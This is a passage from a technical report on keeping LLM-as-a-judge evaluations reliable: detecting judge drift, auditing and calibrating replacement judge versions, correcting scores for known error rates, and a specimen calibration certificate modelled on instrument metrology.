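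Another way to find such changes is to compare the judge's current ranking of the anchors with its earlier one, for which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests using Kendall's tau. A judge that now favours short answers would rank the anchors differently. But a judge that had lowered every grade by 0.1 would rank them the same, so this check would miss the kind of change that Li's method detects best. Both checks can use the same grades, so there is little reason not to run both.

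Li replayed stored grades, so an unchanged judge gave the same grades every time and the baseline was exact. A real judge may grade the same answer differently on different days, so a baseline the company sets from a single round of grading will be slightly wrong. That error makes one of the two games slightly favourable even when the judge has not changed, which could lead to a false alarm with enough anchors. Grading every anchor several times at the start reduces the error.

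A long quiet period can delay detection, because the program usually loses a little money on bad bets while the judge is unchanged. If the stake has shrunk to 0.1 when the judge changes, it has to grow a thousandfold to reach 100. In the noise-free example with a bet of 1, that takes 95 anchors instead of 63.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by starting a new game at every observation and adding up the stakes. Their method looks for changes in a stream of text or images, such as the notes from an AI system that writes up medical appointments, but it could also work for anchors. The guarantee is different, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually give a false alarm. In the ideal case, a threshold of 10,000 means a false alarm comes after at least 10,000 observations on average.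 For a monitor that has to run for years, this guarantee may be more useful than a limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm.

### Choosing when to recheck

Continuous checking suits a judge that grades thousands of answers a week. An evaluator who runs a test suite once a month has no steady flow of answers to monitor, but can recheck the judge on fixed dates or after any known change.

Few evaluators seem to do either. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found 49 studies that used AI judges in healthcare, and none had tested whether the judge's grading stayed the same over time. The review proposes a framework, MedJUDGE, in which the checks depend on the risk to patients:

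| Risk | Example | Proposed monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Summarising research | Fix the judge's version and record dates |
| Moderate | Checking clinical notes that staff will verify | Recalibrate every three months |
| High | Supporting decisions about urgent care | Monitor continuously, with fixed cases whose grades are known |

MedJUDGE also calls for repeating the full validation after any update to the judge, and for an alert when results on the fixed cases move by more than 5%. With 50 cases, three changed verdicts are enough to trigger that alert, and some judges vary that much from one day to the next without any update. A better limit would be based on how much the results vary when the unchanged judge grades the cases several times.

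A known change is the best reason to recheck, and it makes rechecking easier. The evaluator can have the new version grade the anchors once and compare each grade with the old version's grade for the same answer. In Li's data, the stricter prompt changed 55% of the helpfulness grades, and since the average fell by 0.152, most of the changes must have been downwards. At that rate, about 11 of 20 anchors would change. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all 11 would go the same way only about once in 1,000 times. So 20 anchors would probably be enough to detect a change that Li's continuous method needed about 74 anchors (370 ÷ 5) to detect. The continuous method needs more because it compares each anchor with the average of the whole set and has to allow for an unlimited number of looks.

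Evaluators do not always know when a model has changed, even if they use a fixed version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may still change the software or hardware that runs the model, or the model itself, for instance to block a new way of getting round its safeguards. It also says that outsiders hardly monitor these services, because most monitoring methods are too expensive.

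*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper way to detect a changed model. It uses the few prompts for which the two likeliest next words have almost exactly the same probability. When the model is set to always pick the likeliest word, such a prompt produces sometimes one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then only one of the words appears. The method finds these prompts by trying short random inputs, then sends five of them three times each and compares the replies with earlier ones.

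Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. That is roughly one change per service every five months, though these services were all cheap and may not be typical. One provider's public record confirms that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year. The method does not work everywhere, since the researchers found suitable prompts for only about three quarters of the services they tried.

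A broken tie shows that something about the model has changed, though the change may not affect its grading. It is a good reason to have the model regrade the anchors, just as a failed lamp check is a reason to recalibrate a photometer. An evaluator could run the cheap tie check every hour and have the anchors regraded whenever it fails or someone edits the grading prompt. Rechecks on fixed dates would still be useful as a backup.

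### Weekly samples graded by people

None of these checks helps when the judge stays the same but the answers change, because the anchors are old answers. Most monitoring has a similar weakness. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of published practice, found many sources on monitoring changes in a system's inputs or predictions, but only two on monitoring changes in the relationship between the inputs and the correct outputs. People have to grade some recent answers to detect that kind of change.

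*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix did this. The company used AI to write short messages explaining why a member might like a film or series, for instance because it resembles one they have watched. AI judges decided whether each message was good enough to show. A rejected message went back for rewriting up to three times, and the company dropped it if it still failed.

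Every week, people graded about 300 of the messages. The sample included messages that passed at once, passed after rewriting or were dropped by the company. It gave extra weight to newer titles, where problems were most likely to appear first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends mixing ordinary cases, flagged cases and known borderline cases. It warns against reviewing only the cases where the judge and a person disagree, because that misses mistakes the judge shares with another automated part of the system.

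At least three people graded each Netflix message, and the majority grade counted as correct. Kong and colleagues then measured how well the judge and each person matched the majority, for instance in the share of bad messages each rejected. They set the judge's lowest acceptable score at two standard deviations below the human average. If three people reject 90%, 92% and 94% of the bad messages, the average is 92%, the standard deviation is 2 points and the limit is 88%. In a week with harder messages, people disagree more, which lowers the limit, so the judge does not fail merely because the sample was difficult.

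A limit based on three people can be very unstable, however. If they reject 80%, 92% and 98%, the average is 90% but the standard deviation is 9 points, so the limit drops to 72%. Another error raises the limit. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so anyone whose two colleagues disagree with each other is automatically right. The judge has no vote and can be wrong in those cases, which makes people look better by comparison.

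The judges stayed above the limit in every weekly sample during a five-week trial, so none of these checks led Netflix to retune them. This is weak evidence that the judges were stable. If 60 of the 300 messages in a week were bad and a judge rejected 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 8 points, enough to hide a moderate decline. Kong and colleagues also note that the trial was too short to show how well the process handles changes over a year or more.

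The weekly grading also caught problems that the agreement figures could miss. Human graders found messages that met every criterion but were still confusing, and comparisons between stand-up comedians that seemed reasonable but ignored cultural differences. When a problem keeps coming back, Netflix's experts rewrite the graders' guidelines, and the company retunes the affected judges to match. This keeps the judges consistent with the graders, but it also changes the standard, so grades from before and after the rewrite are no longer directly comparable.

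The process takes a lot of work, since three people each grading 300 messages a week adds up to about 47,000 grades a year. A smaller company could grade fewer answers each month and use the anchors to check the judge for changes between samples.

### Retuning on a schedule or after errors

Netflix planned to retune a judge only after it failed a check. Retuning is an adjustment that rewrites the judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to human ones. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared retuning after a failed check with retuning on a schedule. The paper calls the problem "judge drift", but in its experiments the conversations changed while the judge stayed the same, so a metrologist would call the new conversations a new kind of sample.

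The judge scored 500 turns of conversation with shopping chatbots from 1 to 5, and Kleinkop and colleagues measured the average distance between its scores and the human scores. After turn 214, the mix of high and low human scores changed abruptly. On the fixed schedule, the judge was retuned after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so it scored 51 turns of the new mix before it was next retuned.

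Retuning the judge helped until the mix of conversations changed. In one set-up, a stronger model rewrote the scoring guidelines from recent examples. The judge's error was 58% lower than with the original prompt just before the change, but 12% higher just after it, perhaps because the new guidelines fitted the earlier conversations too closely. By the end, the error was 25% lower than with the original prompt.

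For the other approach, the program retuned the judge whenever its average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a limit. These are the median errors over the whole stream for two retuning methods. One rewrites only the scoring guidelines, and the other, GEPA, can revise the whole prompt:

| When retuning takes place | Guidelines only | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Error of 0.4 over 20 turns | 0.47 | 0.49 |
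| Error of 0.6 over 20 turns | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Error of 0.4 over 50 turns | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Error of 0.6 over 50 turns | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Retuning after errors did at least as well as the schedule in seven of the eight cases. The most sensitive setting was best for both methods, but that may have little to do with timing. Even in the best case, the overall error was at least 0.47, above the limit of 0.4, so the program must often have retuned the judge as soon as it had collected another 20 turns. Retuning that often allows up to 25 adjustments in a stream, compared with 6 on the schedule. A comparison with a schedule that makes the same number of adjustments would show whether waiting for errors is worthwhile. Each result comes from only three streams.

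Kleinkop and colleagues assumed that a correct human score arrives immediately after every turn, but they acknowledge that real feedback is slower, rarer and less reliable. If people grade only one answer in a hundred, collecting 20 human scores takes 2,000 answers, and the judge could be wrong throughout. If the judge itself had changed, an evaluator would find out sooner by regrading anchors, but if the answers had changed, the evaluator would have to wait for the human scores.

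## Replacing a judge: when scores can be corrected and when they cannot

An evaluator eventually has to replace a judge, because the provider withdraws the old version or a newer one costs less. Sometimes a simple conversion between old and new scores is enough. In other cases, the evaluator has to regrade the old answers or should not use the new judge at all.

Zhang and Yang studied three pairs of open-weight models as judges: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. They froze each model, so a difference in scores had to come from the version change or from chance. The judges scored research proposals from a pool of 348, based on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the original papers and pointed out flaws. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Before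 each of six stages, Zhang and Yang fixed the prompts, tests and analysis code so they could not choose a favourable test afterwards.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose a judge rates each proposal's soundness and novelty from 1 to 10 and reports the average. The table gives its scores for three proposals, followed by those of three possible replacements:

| Judge | A: soundness 8, novelty 4 | B: soundness 4, novelty 8 | C: soundness 9, novelty 7 | Remedy |
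|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 6 | 6 | 8 | |
| One point more lenient | 7 | 7 | 9 | Calibrate |
| Counts soundness three times as much as novelty | 7 | 5 | 8.5 | Rescore |
| Gives everything a 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Withhold |

The lenient judge scores every case one point higher than the old judge did, so an evaluator can measure the difference on a few anchors and subtract it from every new score.

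The judge that favours soundness has changed the ranking. Proposals A and B both used to score 6 and now score 7 and 5, so no rule for converting old scores into new ones can be right for both. A colorimeter's correction matrix fails for the same reason when two different lights give identical readings. The evaluator must either rescore the old proposals with the new judge or keep the old judge.

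The judge that gives everything a 7 no longer distinguishes between proposals. Rescoring would only produce more 7s, so the evaluator should not use this judge. Zhang and Yang call the three changes origin, order and resolution. Replacing a real judge can combine them.

### What changed in the three pairs

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by 0.31 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.33 on 220 other proposals. The standard deviation was roughly 1.5 points, so the shift was about half a point. Zhang and Yang classify this as mainly a moved zero point.

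Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, but by only 0.11 on the other proposals, where the confidence interval includes zero. That average is small because large differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals rated lowest by human reviewers, and 0.43 more lenient on the third rated highest. It was better at telling good proposals from bad ones, as its scores correlated with the reviewers' soundness ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. An evaluator could therefore have good reason to switch to Gemma 4 and still be unable to compare its scores with the old ones.

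Mistral 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals outside the anchor set. Its average score had risen by 0.45 standard deviations, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that it was somewhat more lenient. Yet it had evidently processed the proposals, since it wrote a different justification for each. The fault lay in how it turned its assessment into a number. When Zhang and Yang prompted it to list defects instead of giving a score, it listed an average of 8.75 in the flawed anchors and 8.0 in the sound ones, whereas Mistral 3.1 had listed slightly more in the sound ones.

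Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in Mistral 3.2's scores, but the spread stayed at least 42% below the old version's. On 48 code-review tasks, the same model used the scale normally, and its most common score made up only 31% of its scores. An evaluator therefore has to test a judge with the prompt it will be given and the kind of material it will grade.

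Many pipelines use a judge to pick the best candidates, so Zhang and Yang also measured how much of the top 30% changed. Part of any such change is chance, because the judges' scores vary from run to run. They later had every judge score the proposals a second time to measure this:

| Pair | Selection changed by the new version, first analysis | Same, second analysis | Changed by rerunning the old version | Changed by rerunning the new version |
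|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 37% | 38% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemma | 39% | 52% | 24% | 11% |
| Mistral | 59% | 34% | 38% | 3% |

For Qwen, about two thirds of the change would have happened without a new version. The change was 12 percentage points larger than in the average rerun. For Gemma the difference was 35 points, by far the largest of the three, which is consistent with the changes in both directions.

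The Mistral figures are hard to interpret because, when most scores are tied, the tie-breaking rule determines which proposals are selected. This may be why the two analyses differ so much. It also explains the 3%, since a fixed rule picks the same proposals every time. In the second analysis, switching to Mistral 3.2 changed less of the selection than rerunning Mistral 3.1 did. The 93% of identical scores is much clearer evidence that the new version is unsuitable.

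The versions might have disagreed only because they differed in subject knowledge. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both Qwen versions and both Gemma versions the same short list of facts from each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and lists of irrelevant facts shrank it at least as much. However, the real lists covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found, so an expert's notes might still bring two versions closer together.

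### Why a correction curve repairs an average but not a ranking

A correction curve converts each old score into the score expected from the new judge. Any sensible curve rises throughout, so it keeps the proposals in the same order and the same ones stay in the top 30%. If the new judge would choose different proposals, the curve cannot be used to identify them.

Even averages can be hard to correct. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 anchors, having decided in advance that it must remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both pairs they tried. With Qwen, the line overshot, turning a gap of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. With Gemma 3, it turned a gap of 0.06 into one of 0.74. Gemma 3 had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, and a line fitted to such a narrow range can be badly wrong outside it.

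More representative proposals improved the correction for Qwen. When Zhang and Yang fitted the line to 40 ordinary proposals picked at random, it typically removed 76% of the average gap. For Gemma, even a line fitted to 80 proposals typically removed only 25%.

The line did little to correct the scores of individual proposals. Fitted to the whole pool, it reduced the spread of the gaps between old and new scores by about 7% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma. When the judges scored everything again, the individual gaps correlated with the earlier ones at 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen. Most of the spread in the Qwen gaps was therefore noise, which no curve could have removed. The Gemma result is more informative because its gaps were largely repeatable.

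A curve can sometimes correct gaps that run in opposite directions, as Gemma's do. If the new judge had only stretched the scale, weak proposals would score lower and strong ones higher, and a steeper line would correct both. But Zhang and Yang's line could have any slope, and it removed almost none of the spread.

An evaluator who needs a new selection does not always have to rescore everything. In a simulation with the Qwen pair, selecting by the old judge's scores recovered 78% of the proposals that would have been selected after full rescoring with the new judge. Combining converted old scores with some new ones raised this to 83%. A statistical model that used 80 to 150 new scores reached 90% to 94%.

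### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on anchors before it grades anything important. They put the cost at about 200 calls to the models. The evaluator asks three questions in order and stops at the first warning sign:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new judge still distinguish? | More than half its scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors score less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold it |
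| Has the ranking changed? | The two versions agree less with each other than each does with its own rerun | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the zero point moved? | More than 10% of the anchors cross the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after most of the results from the open-weight models were in, so the thresholds' agreement with those results proves little. They therefore fixed the limits for separation and for the pass mark, then tested them on two pairs of commercial models. Each trial took 288 calls, because both models scored each of the 48 anchors three times.

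GPT-5.5 gave the anchors an average score of 5.25, 0.45 standard deviations below GPT-5.4's average of 5.96. It still separated sound from flawed proposals well, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark of 6, so the audit recommended calibrating. On 220 other proposals the shift was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions gave different pass-or-fail results for 33% of them. Adjusting the scores with a curve fitted to the anchors reduced this to 19%, but the same proposals stayed in the top 30% because a rising curve doesn't change their order.

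The other pair was DeepSeek's V4 Flash and the more capable V4 Pro. V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient, and 17% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, so the audit again recommended calibrating. Zhang and Yang did not check that advice on other proposals.

Neither trial tested whether the ranking had changed, and for the GPT pair that test would have led to different advice. Single runs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed on the anchors with a Kendall's tau of 0.85, while reruns of the same version agreed at 0.89 and 0.92. The Qwen pair also fails this test. A strict audit would lead to rescoring for the Qwen, Gemma and GPT pairs, and hardly ever to calibration. The test would be more useful if it required a minimum difference in tau before counting a ranking as changed. Skipping it is reasonable for an evaluator who publishes only averages, but not for one who uses the judge to choose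 between candidates.

The audit also depends on a suitable mix of anchors. With Qwen and Gemma, 16 to 24 anchors gave the same verdict as all 48 at least 94% of the time, as long as the smaller set kept a balance of sound and flawed proposals. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors without regard to type, 62% of the draws could not be used to check separation.

### A newer judge may be no better

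A new judge would be easier to accept if it were always more accurate than the old one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether accuracy improved with each step up through four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They ran each comparison on three collections of paired answers with known preferences, for a total of 18 tests.

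Only two improvements remained statistically significant after allowing for the number of tests. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) with the next size up (4 billion). On one collection, LLMBar, this raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. The newest release still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model.

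There is even less reason to trust the latest model on harder judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time.

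The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 did about as well as guessing. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on only 92 pairs, and the best of 19 random guessers would typically also score about 60% on that many pairs. But Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real ability.

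These scores measure agreement with quick human judgements. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. If it wasn't enough, a model that disagrees with the labels could be right.

Newer models have improved quickly at designing experiments, a skill related to judging proposals. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had 20 models design experiments for fixed research problems while a separate model wrote the code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing of the best human expert to reach the same score. By this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. Progress at designing experiments evidently does not guarantee progress at judging proposals, so an evaluator has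 to test a new judge on the task it will perform.

### Correcting for known error rates

For pass/fail verdicts, an evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct a score directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee and colleagues, uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

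Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of wrong ones (its specificity), and a chatbot gets 60 of 100 answers right. The judge passes 54 of the 60 correct answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so the chatbot scores 62%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 0.60.

A new version of the judge has the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 0.70. It passes 12 of the 40 wrong answers instead of 8, so the same chatbot scores 66%. With the old error rates, the formula gives 0.46 ÷ 0.70, or 65.7%, and the chatbot appears to have improved by almost six points. With the new rates, it gives 0.36 ÷ 0.60, or 60%. Using out-of-date rates is worse here than using none, because the uncorrected scores differ by only four points and the formula divides every difference by 0.70, including differences caused by the judge.

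The formula fails for a judge that hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If a judge passes 95% of correct answers and 93% of wrong ones, the divisor is 0.02, and an error of one percentage point in the observed score becomes 50 points in the result. If it passes both at the same rate, the divisor is zero. Mistral 3.2's scores for proposals have the same problem on a numerical scale.

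Evaluators have to estimate the error rates from answers that people have also graded, and Lee and colleagues show how to include that uncertainty. Leaving out small adjustments for sample size, the standard error of the corrected rate is:

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the observed rate over n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. People have graded m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones to estimate q₁ and q₀. If the judge grades 1,000 of the chatbot's answers, and the error rates come from 100 correct and 100 wrong ones, the 95% margin of error on the corrected 60% is 8 points. The uncorrected 62% would have a margin of only 3 points, but around the wrong figure. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the margin on the corrected rate would still be almost 7 points, because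 the estimates of the error rates would be no more precise.

People could instead grade 200 randomly chosen answers from the chatbot and ignore the judge. The margin would again be about 7 points, so this judge saves almost no human work, though a better one would. Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge gives a more precise result than the same number of human grades used directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the judge to improve precision on a system that is right half the time. At 90%, the judge improves precision for systems with a true rate between about 17% and 83%.

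Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. On Chatbot Arena, the correction still brought the average error close to zero for all six chatbots whose win rates they estimated, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar chatbots.

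The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every system. Suppose two chatbots are both right 60% of the time, but the second makes more convincing mistakes, so the judge's specificity is 0.80 for the first and 0.70 for the second. Correcting both scores with 0.80 gives 60% for the first and 65.7% for the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing error rates in this way and recommends calculating sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 separately for each system. It treats a clear difference between systems as a strong sign that the rates should not be shared.

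### Using a fresh sample of human grades

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating the two error rates. The judge grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator measures how far the judge's average on the sample is from the human one:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + (human average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

If the judge passes 62% of all the answers, but on a sample it passes 60% and people pass 58%, the corrected score is 62% minus 2 points, or 60%. The same calculation works for ratings from one to five. When the sample comes at random from the answers the judge is grading, the method is reliable even if the judge has just changed, because the correction uses the judge's current verdicts.

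PPI is much less reliable with an old sample. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 gives a score of 55% to a chatbot that is right 50% of the time, which is 5 points too high. It gives 83% to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, which is 7 points too low. Subtracting the first chatbot's 5-point error from the second chatbot's score gives 78%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score. The formula with error rates gives 90%, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for both chatbots.

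Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true rate in the test at 50% and varied it in the human-graded set from 25% to 75%. Only the formula that uses the judge's error rates stayed unbiased. That result depends on their assumption that the judge misgrades correct answers equally often in both sets, and wrong answers equally often too. If a new chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot, the assumption fails and a fresh human-graded sample is safer. An evaluator with a fixed anchor set and no budget for new human grades has to rely on the error rates.

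### Restating or breaking a published series

Suppose a company has published its chatbot's score every month with the old judge, and now switches to the one with a specificity of 0.70. The simplest repair is to have both judges grade one month's answers and add the difference to all the earlier scores. But the difference depends on how good the chatbot was at the time:

| Truly correct | Old judge | New judge | Difference |
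|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 48% | 7 points |
| 60% | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| 90% | 83% | 84% | 1 point |

NIST's change of lumen was easier to handle because every lamp's figure changed by the same 1.1%, so a single factor converts any older certificate. The company would need a different adjustment for almost every month.

A team that has kept the old answers can have the new judge grade them again. Two years of answers at 500 a month would take 12,000 gradings, which is affordable for most judges. Regrading also deals with changes in ranking, which no conversion of the old scores can do. However, the new judge may be less accurate on old answers, as Singh and colleagues found with judges trained on newer answers. Checking its grades against a few dozen human grades from the early months would reveal a large loss of accuracy.

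If the old answers are gone, the company can still correct each score using the error rates of the judge that produced it. In the example, the last month under the old judge and the first month under the new one would both become 60%. With 1,000 answers a month and a calibration set for each judge of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers graded by people, the margins of error on those two scores are 8 and about 10 points. If the two calibration sets are separate, the margin on the change between those months is almost 13 points. The corrected scores would show large changes across the switch, but not small ones.

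The company has to start a new series instead if nobody measured the old judge's error rates, the provider has withdrawn that judge and the old answers are missing. A published ranking of several chatbots also needs a new series if the answers behind it are gone, because correcting the averages does not show how the new judge would have ranked the chatbots. Publishing both judges' scores for a few months would let readers see how much they differ. The company should label each figure with the judge's version and prompt.

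ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, labelled its results in a similar way when the testing software affected the score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The model scored 99.9% with different software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Comparing the higher score with another model's score on the standard software would attribute the software's effect to the model.

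Published scores can also change without a new judge. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after launching GPT-6 Astra. A publisher that replaces a figure should leave the old one visible, with the date and reason for the change. Otherwise readers who saw the earlier figure could mistake the revision for a change in the model.

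A score can be corrected only if the data behind it were saved. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated before deciding, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. The program counted any first verdict it could not read as a vote for answer A, and it saved neither the original text nor a note of the failure. Without rerunning the experiment, the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from unreadable verdicts.

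An evaluator should therefore store the answers, the judge's full replies and the exact prompt. The evaluator should also run the old judge on the anchors one last time before the provider withdraws it, for the same reason that a technician records a meter's readings before adjusting it.

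## What a certificate for an AI evaluation tool could promise

An evaluator who has recorded a judge's version, prompt and error rates already has most of what a calibration certificate would contain. Publishing these together would let others decide how far to trust the judge's scores. Readers would also need to know the kind of certificate, because "certified" can mean four different things for a physical instrument.

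### Four meanings of "certified"

| Document | What somebody examined | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration certificate | One instrument | How it read against known references on the day of the test |
| Design approval | A few samples of a model | Instruments built to this design can meet the requirements |
| Legal verification | One instrument | It was within the legal limits when an inspector tested it |
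| Accreditation | A laboratory | It is competent to do the listed kinds of test |

A laboratory could properly issue a calibration certificate showing that a butcher's scale reads 12% too high. The certificate wouldn't guarantee that the scale is good enough for selling meat, or that it will read the same next month.

To approve a design, an authority tests samples of the model, often in heat, cold and damp as well as at room temperature. A butcher's scale of that model may still be faulty, so an inspector also has to verify and seal it. A verified scale can legally become less accurate, because OIML's recommendation for such scales allows errors in use twice as large as at the first verification.

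Accreditation applies to the laboratory. Testing and calibration laboratories usually seek it under ISO/IEC 17025. It covers only particular kinds of work, so a laboratory accredited for weights may know nothing about light meters.

The difference between approving a design and testing one unit is smaller for AI models than for instruments such as scales. Two scales from the same factory differ slightly, but two copies of a model are identical, so a test of one could in principle cover them all. However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government institutes, warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, for instance because one has compressed it to save memory.

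The calibration certificate is the most practical of the four for an AI judge because it requires only a careful test and an honest report. Legal verification requires a legal limit, and no law sets how often an AI judge may misgrade an answer to a customer's complaint.

### A specimen certificate

This is a certificate for an invented judge that grades a company's customer-service chatbots. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

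| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model M, version of 14 September 2026, on provider P's standard service, with random sampling switched off |
| Prompt | "Refunds and complaints", version 3.2.0, full text attached |
| Items covered | Single answers in English, 20 to 400 words long, from chatbots A and B |
| Anchor set | Set 7: 200 unedited answers, of which the panel passed 100 and failed 100; none used in writing the prompt |
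| Label uncertainty | Three graders for each answer, unanimous on 164; about 5% of the majority grades may be wrong |
| Sensitivity | 90% (83% to 94%) |
| Specificity | 80% (71% to 87%) |
| Specificity for long complaints | 65% (43% to 82%), from 20 answers |
| Repeatability | A second run on the same day changed 4 of the 200 verdicts |
| Date of test | 1 December 2026 |
| Next check | By 1 March 2027 |
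| Void after | Any change to the model, service, settings or prompt; a change in the refund policy; a leak of the anchors |

The first two entries guard against applying old error rates to what is really a new judge. A product name is not enough, since Guo found that successive versions of Claude Opus could reach very different verdicts on the same papers. The Network recommends recording the version, provider, prompt and settings. It also suggests three-part version numbers for evaluations, where the first number changes for a major redesign and the last for a bug fix. For a judge's prompt, that system could make an important edit look trivial. When Guo removed one sentence from a prompt, the share of acceptances rose by up to 21 points, yet an engineer might well have recorded the edit as a bug fix. The certificate therefore lapses after any edit, however small.

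The certificate's list of covered items protects against the equivalent of spectral mismatch, which occurs when a judge tested on one kind of answer grades another. If the company launches a third chatbot, the certificate does not cover its answers until somebody has tested the judge on a sample of them.

Testing a judge on the same answers used to improve its prompt would make it look more accurate than it is. The Network calls this reuse one of the most common and consequential mistakes in tuning an evaluation. It suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test as a starting point. At 25%, a certificate based on 200 test answers would require 800 graded answers in all, though the Network adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages.

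Label uncertainty matters because mistakes by the panel can look like mistakes by the judge. Suppose 5 of the 100 answers the panel passed are actually wrong. A judge with a true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80% would pass about 85.5 of the 95 good answers and 1 of the 5 bad ones, so its sensitivity would appear to be 86.5%. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the panel, it looks better than it is.

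The certificate gives two error rates because a single accuracy figure depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. This judge agrees with the panel on 85% of the balanced anchor set, but it would correctly assess about 89% of the answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The separate line for long complaints includes an interval because the test established little about them, and a reader might otherwise take 65% as a firm result.

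The repeatability entry helps the evaluator avoid mistaking ordinary variation for drift. A more thorough certificate could separate variation between test items from variation between runs. NIST's report AI 800-3 describes statistical models that can do this for benchmark scores. NIST tried them on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

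A calibration laboratory would normally leave out the date of the next check, because ISO/IEC 17025 forbids it to recommend a recalibration interval on a certificate unless the customer has agreed. In the specimen certificate, the company that uses the judge supplies the date. The date matters only if none of the listed changes has already voided the certificate.

An inspector can see whether somebody has broken the seal on a butcher's scale. A judge that runs on a provider's computers has no seal, so the company may not know that its certificate is void. The cheap tie check that Chauvin and colleagues developed is probably the closest substitute for a seal.

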